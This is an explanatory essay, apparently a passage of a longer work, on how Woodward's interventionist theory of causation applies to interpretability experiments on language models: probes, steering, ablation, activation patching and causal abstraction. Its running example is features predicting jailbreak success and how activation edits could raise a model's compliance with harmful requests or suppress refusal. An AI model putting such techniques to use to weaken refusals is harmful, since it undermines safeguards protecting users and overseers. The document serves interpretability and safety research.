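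Woodward's *Critical Notice* (2003), a review of Pearl's book *Causality*, describes Pearl's view as broadly interventionist too. Pearl's *Reply to Woodward* (2003) clarifies the notion of intervention. The two approaches agree for most calculations but set up the definition differently.

Pearl requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact, apparently including any mechanism by which X affects Y. This is harmless if the causal model is already given, but awkward if interventions are meant to define what it is for X to cause Y. Woodward's conditions therefore concern the manipulation I and the other causes of Y, not the link from X to Y.

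Pearl and Woodward also measure effects differently. Suppose Y = 2X + U, where U is the contribution of the other causes and equals 5. For Pearl, the causal effect of setting X to 3 is the resulting value or distribution of Y, here 11, which includes the contribution of U. Woodward measures the difference in Y between two settings of X. Raising X from 3 to 4 raises Y by 2, which isolates the contribution of X.

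Pearl and Woodward also disagree about whether an intervention must be possible. Pearl's operation can set any variable in the model to any value, regardless of how the change might come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a setting intervention and contrasts it with a requirement that interventions be possible. Woodward requires possibility only in a weak sense. Perhaps any process that moved the moon would also disturb the tides in some other way, for instance because it involved a second massive body. Woodward still accepts the intervention, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to the tides if the moon alone moved. But no one has a coherent idea of what changing a raven into a kitten would involve. Woodward suggests that a claim such as "being a raven causes blackness" is unclear for this reason, and that a claim about the genes behind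 the bird's pigment would be better.

Setting values also doesn't explain the direction of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* credit this point to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. One can solve the equation linking the moon's pull to the tides for either variable, and so calculate how the pull would differ if the tides were different, but the tides don't cause the moon's pull. In a language model, the order of computation supplies the direction, since overwriting an activation affects only later computations.

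Woodward seems to have changed his view of impossible interventions. Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism* distinguishes four readings of Woodward's definition of a direct cause. On the reading that best fits his 2003 book, X directly causes Y only if it is possible to intervene on X while holding all the other variables fixed. If that is impossible, the causal claim is false. In a 2008 paper, Woodward instead treats such claims as ill-defined. This matters for features that are functions of other variables, because it may be impossible to change such a feature while holding those variables fixed.

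### The charge of circularity

Woodward explains causation in terms of interventions, which he in turn explains in terms of causation. Intervening on X means causing it to change, and M1 to M4 add further causal requirements. Woodward concedes in his encyclopedia entry that critics have, if anything, understated how circular such theories are.

Woodward replied in 1997 that one can find out whether something is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. To check whether assigning a drug in a trial counts as an intervention, one needs to know how the experimenter assigned it, what else the assignment affected, and what else influences recovery, but not whether the drug works. The conditions require that if I changes Y, it does so only through X, which leaves open whether Y changes at all.

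This reply shows that people can use the definition despite its circularity. They still need causal knowledge from elsewhere, and Woodward accepts that testing some causal claims means assuming others. With a language model, much of that knowledge comes from the program, which specifies what each step of the computation takes as input. An experimenter who uses a random number generator to choose which runs to edit can be confident about M3. But the experimenter can't easily tell from the code whether an edit to one feature also changes another feature that matters for compliance.

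Although Woodward's definition is circular, it is not compatible with every causal judgement, since it conflicts with other theories of causation. Causal process theories require a cause to be connected to its effect by a continuous process that transfers energy or some other conserved quantity. In Woodward's counterexample, from the bacterium *E. coli*, lactose disables an agent that would otherwise block production of the enzyme that digests lactose. No energy passes from the lactose to the enzyme, yet adding or removing lactose changes whether the bacterium makes the enzyme. Woodward's account therefore counts lactose as a cause, which agrees with how biologists speak. A jailbreak that worked by suppressing refusal would have the same structure, since it would disable something that would otherwise have prevented compliance.

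Some philosophers have tried to avoid this circularity. Glynn (2013) keeps the causal models but evaluates counterfactuals by the method of David Lewis, who imagined a small miracle bringing about the change. Woodward responds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* that it is unclear where to insert the miracles without causal information. In the pill example, one would already have to know that pregnancy lies between the pill and thrombosis to decide which variables to hold fixed.

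### Does the account say what causation is?

In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) argues that interventionism fails as a theory of what causation is or of what causal claims mean. Strandin considers the theory's circularity vicious and argues that it makes the conditions too weak to define causation. Strandin also concludes that Woodward's theory cannot succeed as a less direct kind of definition, such as an implicit one.

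A circular definition can be too weak to rule out an absurd belief. Suppose someone believes that nothing can cause anything. An intervention on X has to cause a change in X, so this person must also believe that interventions are impossible. Woodward's definition then implies that X does not cause Y, for every X and Y, which is consistent with the person's belief. We therefore need grounds other than the definition for believing that some things are causes.

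Woodward (2014), in *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism*, answers by defending the account as a contribution to methodology rather than a set of theses about the metaphysics of causation. Researchers can use it to work out what a causal claim commits them to and how to test it, without reducing causation to something else. Woodward adds in his encyclopedia entry that there will usually be an ordinary scientific explanation of why an outcome would change under an intervention. For a drug, the explanation might be a biochemical mechanism, and for a language model it would be the weights and the arithmetic performed with them. He sees no reason to assume that such explanations must avoid causal or counterfactual notions.

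The answer defends the account's usefulness well, but it also gives up part of the original claim. Baumgartner notes that Woodward had explicitly presented the book's formula for direct causation as a definition. Strandin agrees that part of the theory is useful, and proposes keeping a sufficient condition for causation and treating the result as a theory of interventions and what we can infer from them.

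For experiments on language models, the disagreement matters more to negative results than to positive ones. If a genuine intervention on a feature changes compliance, SC implies that the feature is causally relevant, and one can accept SC without taking it to define causation. But NC is needed to conclude that a feature is irrelevant because no intervention on it would change compliance, and someone who rejects the definition can also reject NC.

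## The feature as a variable: reading a direction and changing it

Both SC and NC are about interventions on X, so a researcher has to say what X is before testing whether it causes compliance. A linear probe for jailbreak success offers at least four candidates:

- the probe's output, p = σ(w·h + b)
- the projection of the activation onto the probe's weight vector w
- the projection onto the difference between the class means, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation over successful jailbreaks and μ₀ the average over failed ones
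- the concept that the label names

For a linear probe, the first two are the same variable on different scales, because p rises whenever w·h rises. The third usually points in a different direction.

The fourth is harder to identify. A label such as "harmful request" describes the prompt, which comes before the activation, so changing the label means rewriting the prompt. The label "successful jailbreak" describes the answer, which comes after the activation, and is just another name for compliance, so it can't be a cause of compliance. Baumgartner points out that nobody can intervene on a variable with respect to itself, because any change to the cause is already a change to the effect. A probe trained on success labels therefore finds something in the activations that predicts compliance, but doesn't identify what it is. It could be a representation of harm, a persona or an output format,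 or a mixture of these.

### Why the best probe points away from the class difference

A good probe for telling two classes apart has to account for how activations vary within each class, as well as for the difference between the class averages. The best direction is therefore generally different from the one that joins the two averages.

Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies among prompts with the same label and how strongly the coordinates vary together. For any weight vector w, the class averages of the score w·h differ by w·Δμ, and the variance of the score within a class is wᵀΣw. A good probe makes the first large relative to the second, so it maximises

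J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw = cΔμ, where c = wᵀΣw / (w·Δμ) is just a number. The length of w doesn't affect J, so c can be dropped:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

This direction is the Fisher discriminant. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, no other score separates them better. It points the same way as Δμ when, for example, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

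Suppose activations have only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Within each class both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The class means differ by (1, 0), so on average successful jailbreaks have a higher x₁ than failed ones and the same x₂. Then

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1/0.36) × (1, −0.8),

and the best probe points along (1, −0.8). It gives x₂ almost as much weight as x₁, even though x₂ says nothing about the class on its own.

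This is because x₂ can be used to estimate the noise in x₁. Within a class, x₁ rises by 0.8 on average for each unit increase in x₂. Subtracting 0.8x₂ from x₁ removes that part of the variation and reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1 to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The average scores of the two classes still differ by 1. If the classes are normally distributed and equally common, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies Φ(1/(2 × 0.6)) = 80% of prompts correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Using x₁ alone gives Φ(1/2) = 69%.

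| Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Effect of a push of length 1 on x₁ | Effect on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class difference, (1, 0) | 69% | +1 | 0 |
| Best probe, (1, −0.8) | 80% | +0.78 | −0.62 |

Steering along the probe's direction therefore changes x₂, which does not differ between the two classes. It also raises x₁ while lowering x₂, although the two normally rise and fall together, so it moves the activation towards combinations of values that prompts rarely produce.

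Neuroscientists ran into this problem with classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal is present in each measurement. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so both channels get weights of equal size. A surgeon using those weights to decide where to cut could remove tissue that has nothing to do with the signal.

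Haufe and colleagues also prove that every linear filter has a unique corresponding pattern. For a single probe it is

a = Σₕw / var(w·h),

where Σₕ is the covariance of the activations over all prompts, with both classes together. In the two-dimensional example with equal classes, w = (1, −0.8) gives Σₕw = (0.61, 0) and var(w·h) = 0.61, so a = (1, 0). The formula recovers the class difference from the probe's weights.

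But the pattern is still only an association. The class means would also differ along a direction that, like a barometer's needle, tracked the outcome without causing it. The derivation doesn't show that the class difference is always the better direction for steering either, because that depends on what the later layers respond to. If they respond only to x₁, a push of length 1 changes their input by 1 along (1, 0) and by 0.78 along the probe. If they compute x₁ − 0.8x₂, the same push changes that quantity by 1 along (1, 0) and by 1.28 along the probe.

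### Comparing probing and steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested which directions work better in three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used a family of directions that runs from a close relative of the Fisher discriminant to the class difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how far the direction departs from the discriminant. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4) and λ = 10 gives roughly (1, −0.07). In practice λ must be positive, because there are thousands of coordinates, and the estimated Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance of a coordinate.

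A direction could seem to steer well only because pushing along it disrupted the model. To control for this, the researchers measured how much each push changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They then compared the steering effects of all directions at the strengths where that change reached the same fixed level.

They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. They measured the effect of steering on truthfulness as the change in how strongly the model favoured a true answer over the best false one, and on sentiment as the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen text with the concept a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it.

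Probing worked best near λ = τ, where its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. At the class difference, its AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the class difference, between 10τ and 316τ. Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were at least as far along the path to the class difference as the best probing directions.

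How well the probe steered compared with the class difference depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the class difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the class difference, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering.

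Probing and steering directions also transfer differently between models. A probe's weights turn an activation into a score, whereas a steering direction is added to the activation, so the two need different conversion rules. With the right rule for each, a transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of its above-chance performance. The class difference kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker caution that imperfect maps between the models may explain part of that loss.

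None of these experiments involved jailbreaks. The closest one used a third concept, "unknown", derived from questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Steering towards it made the models decline to answer more often. In Llama, steering along the class difference turned 44% of uncertain errors into abstentions, and steering along the probe direction turned 32%. In Qwen the figures were 30% and 28%, and in Gemma both were 18%. The gap between probing and steering was smallest for the behaviour most like refusal, so the truthfulness results don't reliably indicate how large it would be for jailbreaks. The study also used directions calculated from the formula, and a logistic regression trained on few examples can give a different direction.

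### Good decoding with poor steering

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (*How Language Models Choose Sides*, 2026) studied a behaviour closer to jailbreaking. They gave models conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, with one asking for JSON, a data format, and the other for plain prose, for example. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only about 10% of conflicts. A probe on its activations at the end of the prompt predicted whose instruction it would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on the two outcomes. A classifier given only the type of conflict and how the instructions were worded reached 80%.

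The researchers built probes by three standard methods, including the class difference and a version of the Fisher discriminant. All three predicted the outcome well, but their directions were very different. The absolute cosine between the class difference and the discriminant averaged 0.022 across layers, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would average about 0.012. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "the direction that predicts the outcome" causes it without saying which direction is meant.

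They then steered the model on four of the conflicts, counting only coherent answers. Without steering, it followed the developer 13.2% of the time:

| Direction added at layer 12 | Followed the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Discriminant, which separated the outcomes best | 15.6% |
| Average of four probes, one for each conflict | 53.0% |

The four separate probes were much weaker than their average. At a somewhat lower strength, each gave between 11% and 26%, while the average gave 39.5%. Each probe may have combined something common to all the conflicts with peculiarities of its own, and averaging may have cancelled some of those peculiarities. The same might hold for probes trained on separate jailbreak methods. But the conflicts in the steering experiment were about format and wording, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to safety.

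The second case is *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), which studied a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. A probe used the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning about a logic problem, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Some of the difference came from recognising hard questions, but when one answer to a question was correct and another was incorrect, the probe still scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. Kirin also tried to improve the model's answers by steering along directions taken from probes, but every attempt failed. He compares the signal to a fuel gauge, because moving the needle does not add fuel.

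This failure is limited evidence about jailbreaks. The steering directions came from probes in Kirin's earlier work, not from the probe that scored 0.758. Also, if a model can't solve a problem, steering may not be able to make it produce the correct answer, whereas a model that refuses a harmful request can often produce the harmful answer.

In both cases, a failed push along a probe's weight vector gives little evidence about whether the feature is causally relevant. The discriminant of Balp-Straffon and colleagues may have failed because, as in the two-dimensional example, much of the push went into coordinates that help in reading the signal but do not help produce the outcome.

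### Many ways to set a projection

Fixing the projection of a 2,048-dimensional activation onto the feature's direction leaves 2,047 dimensions free, so many different activations give the feature the same value. A researcher who wants to change the feature by a given amount therefore has to choose among them.

Return to the two-dimensional probe, whose score is x₁ − 0.8x₂, and suppose that compliance depends only on x₁, rising by 10 percentage points for each unit. The following edits all raise the score by exactly 1:

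| Edit | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ alone | +1 | 0 | +10 points |
| Push along the probe's weights | +0.61 | −0.49 | +6.1 points |
| Lower x₂ alone | 0 | −1.25 | 0 |

Raising the score by 1 has no single effect on compliance here. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such a manipulation ambiguous, meaning that the value of the variable doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes.

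Their example is total cholesterol, which combines LDL cholesterol, a cause of heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which helps to prevent it. Total cholesterol is medium if one kind is high and the other low. In their made-up figures, the probability of heart disease is then 10% if HDL is high and 80% if LDL is high. Across the whole population the probability is about 48%, so setting total cholesterol to medium can lower the risk or raise it, depending on the diet or drug used.

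Observation and experiment can both mislead here. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, the same figures imply a 61% risk, which differs from the risk under either manipulation. A randomised trial of one drug would give a definite result, but it would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might do the opposite. An experiment that steers a model in only one way has the same limitation.

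Spirtes and Scheines also describe a version in which the risk depends only on total cholesterol: 10% for low, 30% for medium and 80% for high, whichever kind makes up the total. They call this effect determinate, since every way of setting total cholesterol to a given level results in the same risk. A variable can have a determinate effect on one outcome and not on another. If HDL alone causes some other disease, the effect of total cholesterol on that disease is ambiguous.

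Woodward's definition of a total cause requires only that some intervention on X would change Y. A statement such as "if the score were one higher, compliance would be 10 points higher" requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the natural interventionist reading of such a statement is that every intervention setting X to that value would produce the stated result, at least in the relevant background circumstances. The statement is false in the table above.

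Researchers usually avoid the ambiguity by making the shortest possible change, which moves the activation along the direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. This convention gives each experiment a definite meaning, but jailbreak prompts don't change activations only along the direction. A prompt might raise the probe's score by lowering x₂, and a researcher relying on steering results from the shortest change would then wrongly predict that the prompt increases compliance. To test whether a feature's effect is determinate, a researcher can set the feature to the same value in several ways and compare the results.

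### Can a feature be a cause at all?

A more radical objection is that no one can intervene on a feature in any way. Baumgartner developed the argument for mental states and the physical states that underlie them. Philosophers say that one thing supervenes on another if the first can't change without some change in the second, and a feature supervenes on the activation in this sense. Applied to features, the argument runs as follows:

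1. A feature is a function of the activation, so it can't change unless the activation changes.
2. The activation affects the answer by a route that bypasses the feature. The later layers take the activation as input, while the feature is only a number that a researcher calculates from it.
3. By Woodward's definition, an intervention on the feature must be independent of every cause of the answer that acts by a route bypassing the feature.
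4. So an intervention on the feature must be independent of the activation.
5. But by the first premise, any change to the feature comes with a change to the activation.

So there are no interventions on the feature with respect to the answer. Leaving the activation out of the causal model doesn't change this, since the third premise covers all causes of the answer, including those the researcher hasn't listed.

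What this means for causal claims depends on how one reads Woodward's definition of a direct cause. Baumgartner applies his four readings to three claims. Translated to language models, the second claim is that the feature causes the exact words of the answer, and the third that it causes compliance:

| What "X directly causes Y" requires | X causes itself | Feature causes the exact words | Feature causes compliance |
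|---|---|---|---|
| If someone intervened on X with all else fixed, Y would change | True | True | True |
| An intervention on X is possible, and Y would change if all else were fixed | False | False | True |
| An intervention on X with all else fixed is possible and changes Y (Woodward's 2003 book) | False | False | False |
| As in the row above, but the claim is ill-defined if no such intervention is possible (Woodward's 2008 paper) | Ill-defined | Ill-defined | Ill-defined |

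The first reading makes every causal claim true, but only because a conditional counts as true when its "if" part is impossible. On the second reading, a feature can cause compliance even though it can't cause the words, because the activation causes the words, and the words determine whether the answer complies without causing it to. No reading allows features to cause both the words and compliance while also ruling out that anything causes itself, which is what a defender of features would want.

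Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments of this kind make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. Researchers hold other variables fixed to make sure that those variables aren't responsible for the change in the outcome. This makes sense for the air pressure behind a barometer, which could have been different while the needle stayed put, but not for the activation that defines a feature, because the feature can't change while that activation stays the same. So Woodward rejects the third premise for variables related by definition, and allows that a feature can be a cause without being identical to the activation.

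The cholesterol example supports Woodward. In the version where only the total matters, lowering total cholesterol by any means would lower the risk of heart disease, so it would be odd to deny that the total was a cause. Yet Baumgartner's argument would rule out interventions on the total, because the total can't change while HDL and LDL both stay the same.

Researchers who hold the two views would report the same experiment on a feature differently. On Baumgartner's strict readings, a researcher can say that changing the activation from h to h + αr made the model comply, but not that the projection onto r caused compliance. Little of the evidence is lost, but the researcher can't claim that the projection is what matters whatever the rest of the activation looks like. On Woodward's view, the researcher can make that claim but has to defend it.

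Under Woodward's reply, a researcher may change the activation along with the feature, but it is still ambiguous which other features of the activation to hold fixed. Raising the probe's score by 1 has an effect of 10 points if x₂ is held fixed and zero if x₁ is held fixed, and the definition of the score doesn't favour either choice. It is therefore reasonable to accept features as causes, provided that anyone who calls a feature a cause says what they held fixed and checks that the effect doesn't depend too much on that choice.

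### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) apply it to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*. They observe that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a network, since we have its weights and can compute the result of any change, but we lack a description in terms that people understand. The theory gives conditions under which a simple description, such as "the prompt raises the feature, and the feature causes compliance", is faithful to the details.

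Call the detailed model L and the coarse one H. The theory uses two maps. The first, τ, turns each state of L into a state of H, for example by calculating a projection from an activation and a verdict of compliance from an answer. The second, ω, turns each intervention on L into an intervention on H. H is an exact summary of L if, for every intervention i in the permitted set,

τ(result of i in L) = result of ω(i) in H.

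The condition requires that editing the network and then summarising the result give the same answer as making the corresponding edit in the summary. This gives us a way to check whether the demand for determinate effects is met. Total cholesterol fails the test in the first version of the example, because two interventions on HDL and LDL can both set the total to medium but lead to different risks. It passes in the second version.

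A complication is that features are usually spread over many coordinates, and two features may use the same ones. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's value outright, so it can't change one feature of a coordinate and keep another. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow operations that take the old mechanism as input and return a new one. Setting a projection to c is an example:

h′ = h + (c − r·h)r

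The new activation depends on the old one, because the edit preserves everything perpendicular to r. One can also describe the edit as an ordinary intervention in rotated coordinates. If r = (0.6, 0.8) and the perpendicular direction is s = (−0.8, 0.6), the activation (3, 1) has projections 2.6 onto r and −1.8 onto s. Replacing 2.6 with 3.6 and rotating back gives (3.6, 1.8), the same result as the formula.

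The main experimental tool in this theory is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on another input. Activation patching is an interchange intervention on a whole activation or on one component in rotated coordinates. To test a feature, a researcher could take pairs of prompts, copy the feature's value from the second prompt into the run on the first, and check whether the language model complies when the coarse model predicts that it will. The proportion of correct predictions measures how well the coarse model approximates the language model. This measure is useful because exact summaries of large networks are probably rare. The theory as Geiger and colleagues present it is deterministic, so applying it to sampled answers would require fixing the random choices or extending the theory to probabilities.

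A feature can pass this test for one set of edits and fail it for another. In the two-dimensional example, if a researcher edits only x₁, raising the probe's score by 1 always raises compliance by 10 points. If the researcher also edits x₂, the same rise in the score can leave compliance unchanged.

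## Clean interventions: which operations on activations qualify

A feature's effect can depend on how a researcher changes it, so each experiment has to be judged by the edit it uses. Five kinds of edit are common in research on language models. In the table, h is the original activation, r is a unit direction and h′ is the activation that the later layers receive. The last column uses two example prompts, whose projections onto r are 4 and 7. In this model, projections onto r normally lie between 3 and 8.

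| Edit | New activation | Projections of 4 and 7 become |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h′ = h + αr | 6 and 9, if α = 2 |
| Directional ablation | h′ = h − (r·h)r | 0 and 0 |
| Ablation to a mean | h′ = h − (r·h)r + mr | 5 and 5, if the mean projection m is 5 |
| Probe-guided change | h′ = h + ε sign(∇p(h)) | values that depend on the rest of each activation |
| Patching along a direction | h′ = h + (r·hₛ − r·h)r | 6 and 6, if the source prompt's projection is 6 |

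In the patching formula, hₛ is the activation from a run on another prompt, the source. In the probe-guided change, ∇p(h) is the gradient of the probe's output, which lists how quickly the output rises with each coordinate of h. The formula gives the simplest version, which moves every coordinate by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the output. With a linear probe, the edit is the same for every prompt, as in steering, but with a non-linear probe it differs from prompt to prompt.

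### Changing an activation and changing a feature

Overwriting a whole activation with one from another run is close to an ideal intervention on that activation. The activation's value no longer depends on anything earlier in the run being modified, as M1 requires. The overwrite directly changes only that activation, so it can affect the answer only through it (M2), and anything else that changes does so as a result (M4). M3 holds if the experimenter picks the source prompt at random.

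Editing the activation at one position tests only that activation, and other positions may carry the same information. In an example from *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), two versions of a film review differed in two words. Patching the activation at either word alone moved the model's answer about half as far as patching every position in the layer.

Overwriting an activation changes all its features at once. If the model then complies, the researcher knows that something in the activation matters, but not what. Patching along the direction r is narrower, because it preserves everything perpendicular to r. But it can still change other features that matter to compliance, since those features may not be perpendicular to r.

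Suppose r represents the harmfulness of the request and another direction q represents a persona, with r·q = 0.3. Steering by 10 along r then also moves the projection onto q by 3. If later layers depend on q but not r, compliance may change and the researcher will wrongly attribute the change to r. The edit is fat-handed, and Woodward's reply to Baumgartner doesn't cover this case, because the persona could have been held fixed. Steering along r − 0.3q would have changed the projection onto r without changing the projection onto q.

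The next table applies the conditions to each edit. In every row except the first, X is the feature, which is the probe's output for the probe-guided change and the projection onto r for the other edits. All the edits meet M2 if we treat the activation's other features as separate variables, in which case disturbing those features counts against M4.

| Edit | M1: X depends only on the edit | M3: no cause of the edit affects the answer another way | M4: other causes of the answer stay the same |
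|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the activation, with the activation as X | Yes | Yes, with a random source | Yes |
| Overwriting the activation, with a feature as X | Yes | Yes, with a random source | No |
| Steering | No | Yes, if α is fixed in advance | Uncertain, and less likely as α grows |
| Directional ablation | Yes | Yes | Uncertain, especially if zero is an unusual value |
| Ablation to a mean | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
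| Probe-guided change | Usually no | No, if the probe is non-linear | Unlikely, since nearly every coordinate moves |
| Patching along a direction | Yes | Yes, with a random source | Uncertain |

### Soft edits and the choice of zero

Steering is a soft intervention, so the projection still depends on the prompt. Comparing the same prompt with and without steering shows a real effect of the edit, but the steering strength is the amount added to the feature's value, not the value itself. If a model complied whenever the projection exceeded 8, steering by 2 would change the outcome only for prompts that started between 6 and 8. The average effect would depend on how many such prompts the researcher had included.

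Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, call a method standardised if its setting determines the behaviour regardless of the prompt. Steering was not standardised in Llama 3 8B, because the same strength had different effects on harmful and harmless prompts. Setting the projection to a chosen value, measured from a known average, made the effects on the two kinds of prompt much more similar, but not identical.

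Directional ablation also sets the projection, but always to zero, and a projection of zero need not mean that the feature is absent. A network modified to add a constant vector to every activation and subtract it again before each use would behave exactly like the original, yet setting a projection to zero would have a different effect in each. Marshall and colleagues point out that typical activations often lie far from zero. When they applied directional ablation to a recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, the model produced nonsense. Setting the projection to its average for prompts without the target behaviour produced coherent text.

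A researcher who ablates a feature to its mean has to choose which prompts to average over. Setting the feature to its mean over all prompts removes its variation between prompts, while using the mean over prompts that the model answers sets it to a level typical of answering. The two interventions may affect compliance differently.

### Edits that depend on the prompt or the outcome

An edit guided by a non-linear probe is computed from the activation, which depends on the prompt. The prompt also affects compliance in other ways, so it is a common cause of the edit and the outcome, and M3 rules out such common causes. If a researcher edits each activation until the probe predicts success, prompts that were already close to succeeding will need the smallest edits. Across prompts, small edits will then seem to work better than large ones, even if the size of the edit makes no difference.

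Comparing each prompt with and without its edit avoids this confounding, because the prompt stays the same. But the edits may have changed different things in different prompts, so it's hard to say what caused the average effect.

Researchers also need to be careful when they choose a direction or strength by its effect on the outcome. Suppose a model complies 20% of the time, and a researcher tries 100 directions that have no effect, sampling 50 answers for each. By chance alone, the best direction will show a compliance rate of about 34%. Chance variation in those 50 answers influenced both the choice of direction and its measured effect. Testing the chosen direction on new prompts would give a rate of about 20%.

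Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes such a choice automatically by training a direction, or a set of directions, so that patching along it produces the answer the researcher wants. Tests on held-out prompts can show that the trained direction works in general, but not that it produces the answer through the mechanism the model normally uses.

### Activations that no prompt would produce

M1 to M4 don't require an intervention to give X a value that occurs naturally, so an extreme edit can establish causal relevance in Woodward's minimal sense. It is much weaker evidence about real jailbreaks, because there may be no prompt that produces the edited activations. Extreme edits are also more likely to disturb other features.

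Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that edits often produce unnatural activations even when each part is natural. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They also examined three common methods, including DAS and adding the difference between class averages. In each case, the distribution of edited activations differed from the natural one by more than natural samples differed from each other.

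Some of these departures are harmless, because later layers don't respond to them. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a network puts an activation in class A if any of three units is active. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and replaces negative results with zero. It is inactive for every natural activation of either class. Adding the difference between the class averages to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the third unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two at zero, so the network puts the edited activation in class A because of a unit that plays no part in classifying natural members of A.

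When Grant and colleagues moved the edited activation to the nearest point between the natural members of A, the third unit became inactive and the network no longer put the example in class A. They conclude that the original effect came from leaving the natural range. But that point is the average of class A, and the network doesn't put the average in class A either. Ablation to a mean has the same weakness, because if the prompts fall into two clusters, their average may lie in a gap between them where no prompt's activation falls.

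An unnatural activation can seem harmless in one context and change the model's behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how far their edits depart from natural activations and to repeat experiments in different contexts. They also trained distributed alignment search (DAS) with a penalty for such departures, which brought edited activations in a 7-billion-parameter model closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They caution that smaller departures reduce the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

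### The dispute over dormant routes

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already argued that patching along a direction can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. They illustrated this with a network that returns its input x. It copies x into its first and third hidden units and leaves the second at zero. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the first unit has no effect and the second would have one if anything changed it. The table shows what happens when one patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

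| What one patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the same output as patching the third unit, which normally carries the signal. The projection onto this direction differs between the two runs only because the first unit differs, and that unit can't affect the output. But the patch moves the activation along the whole direction, so it also changes the second unit, which does affect the output.

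Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The prompt mentions Mary and John and ends just before naming the person John gives a bottle of milk to, and the model predicts "Mary". Patching from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should make it prefer "John". The researchers used DAS to find one direction in an MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later processing. For the MLP, they could identify this part exactly, because a matrix maps the 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. For the residual stream, they approximated it using the three attention heads thought to contribute most to the prediction.

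| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, ineffective part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, ineffective part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

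A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The MLP direction also worked on held-out sentences with new names, places and templates, so overfitting alone doesn't explain its effect. Yet patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original preference. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions need not reflect anything the model has learned.

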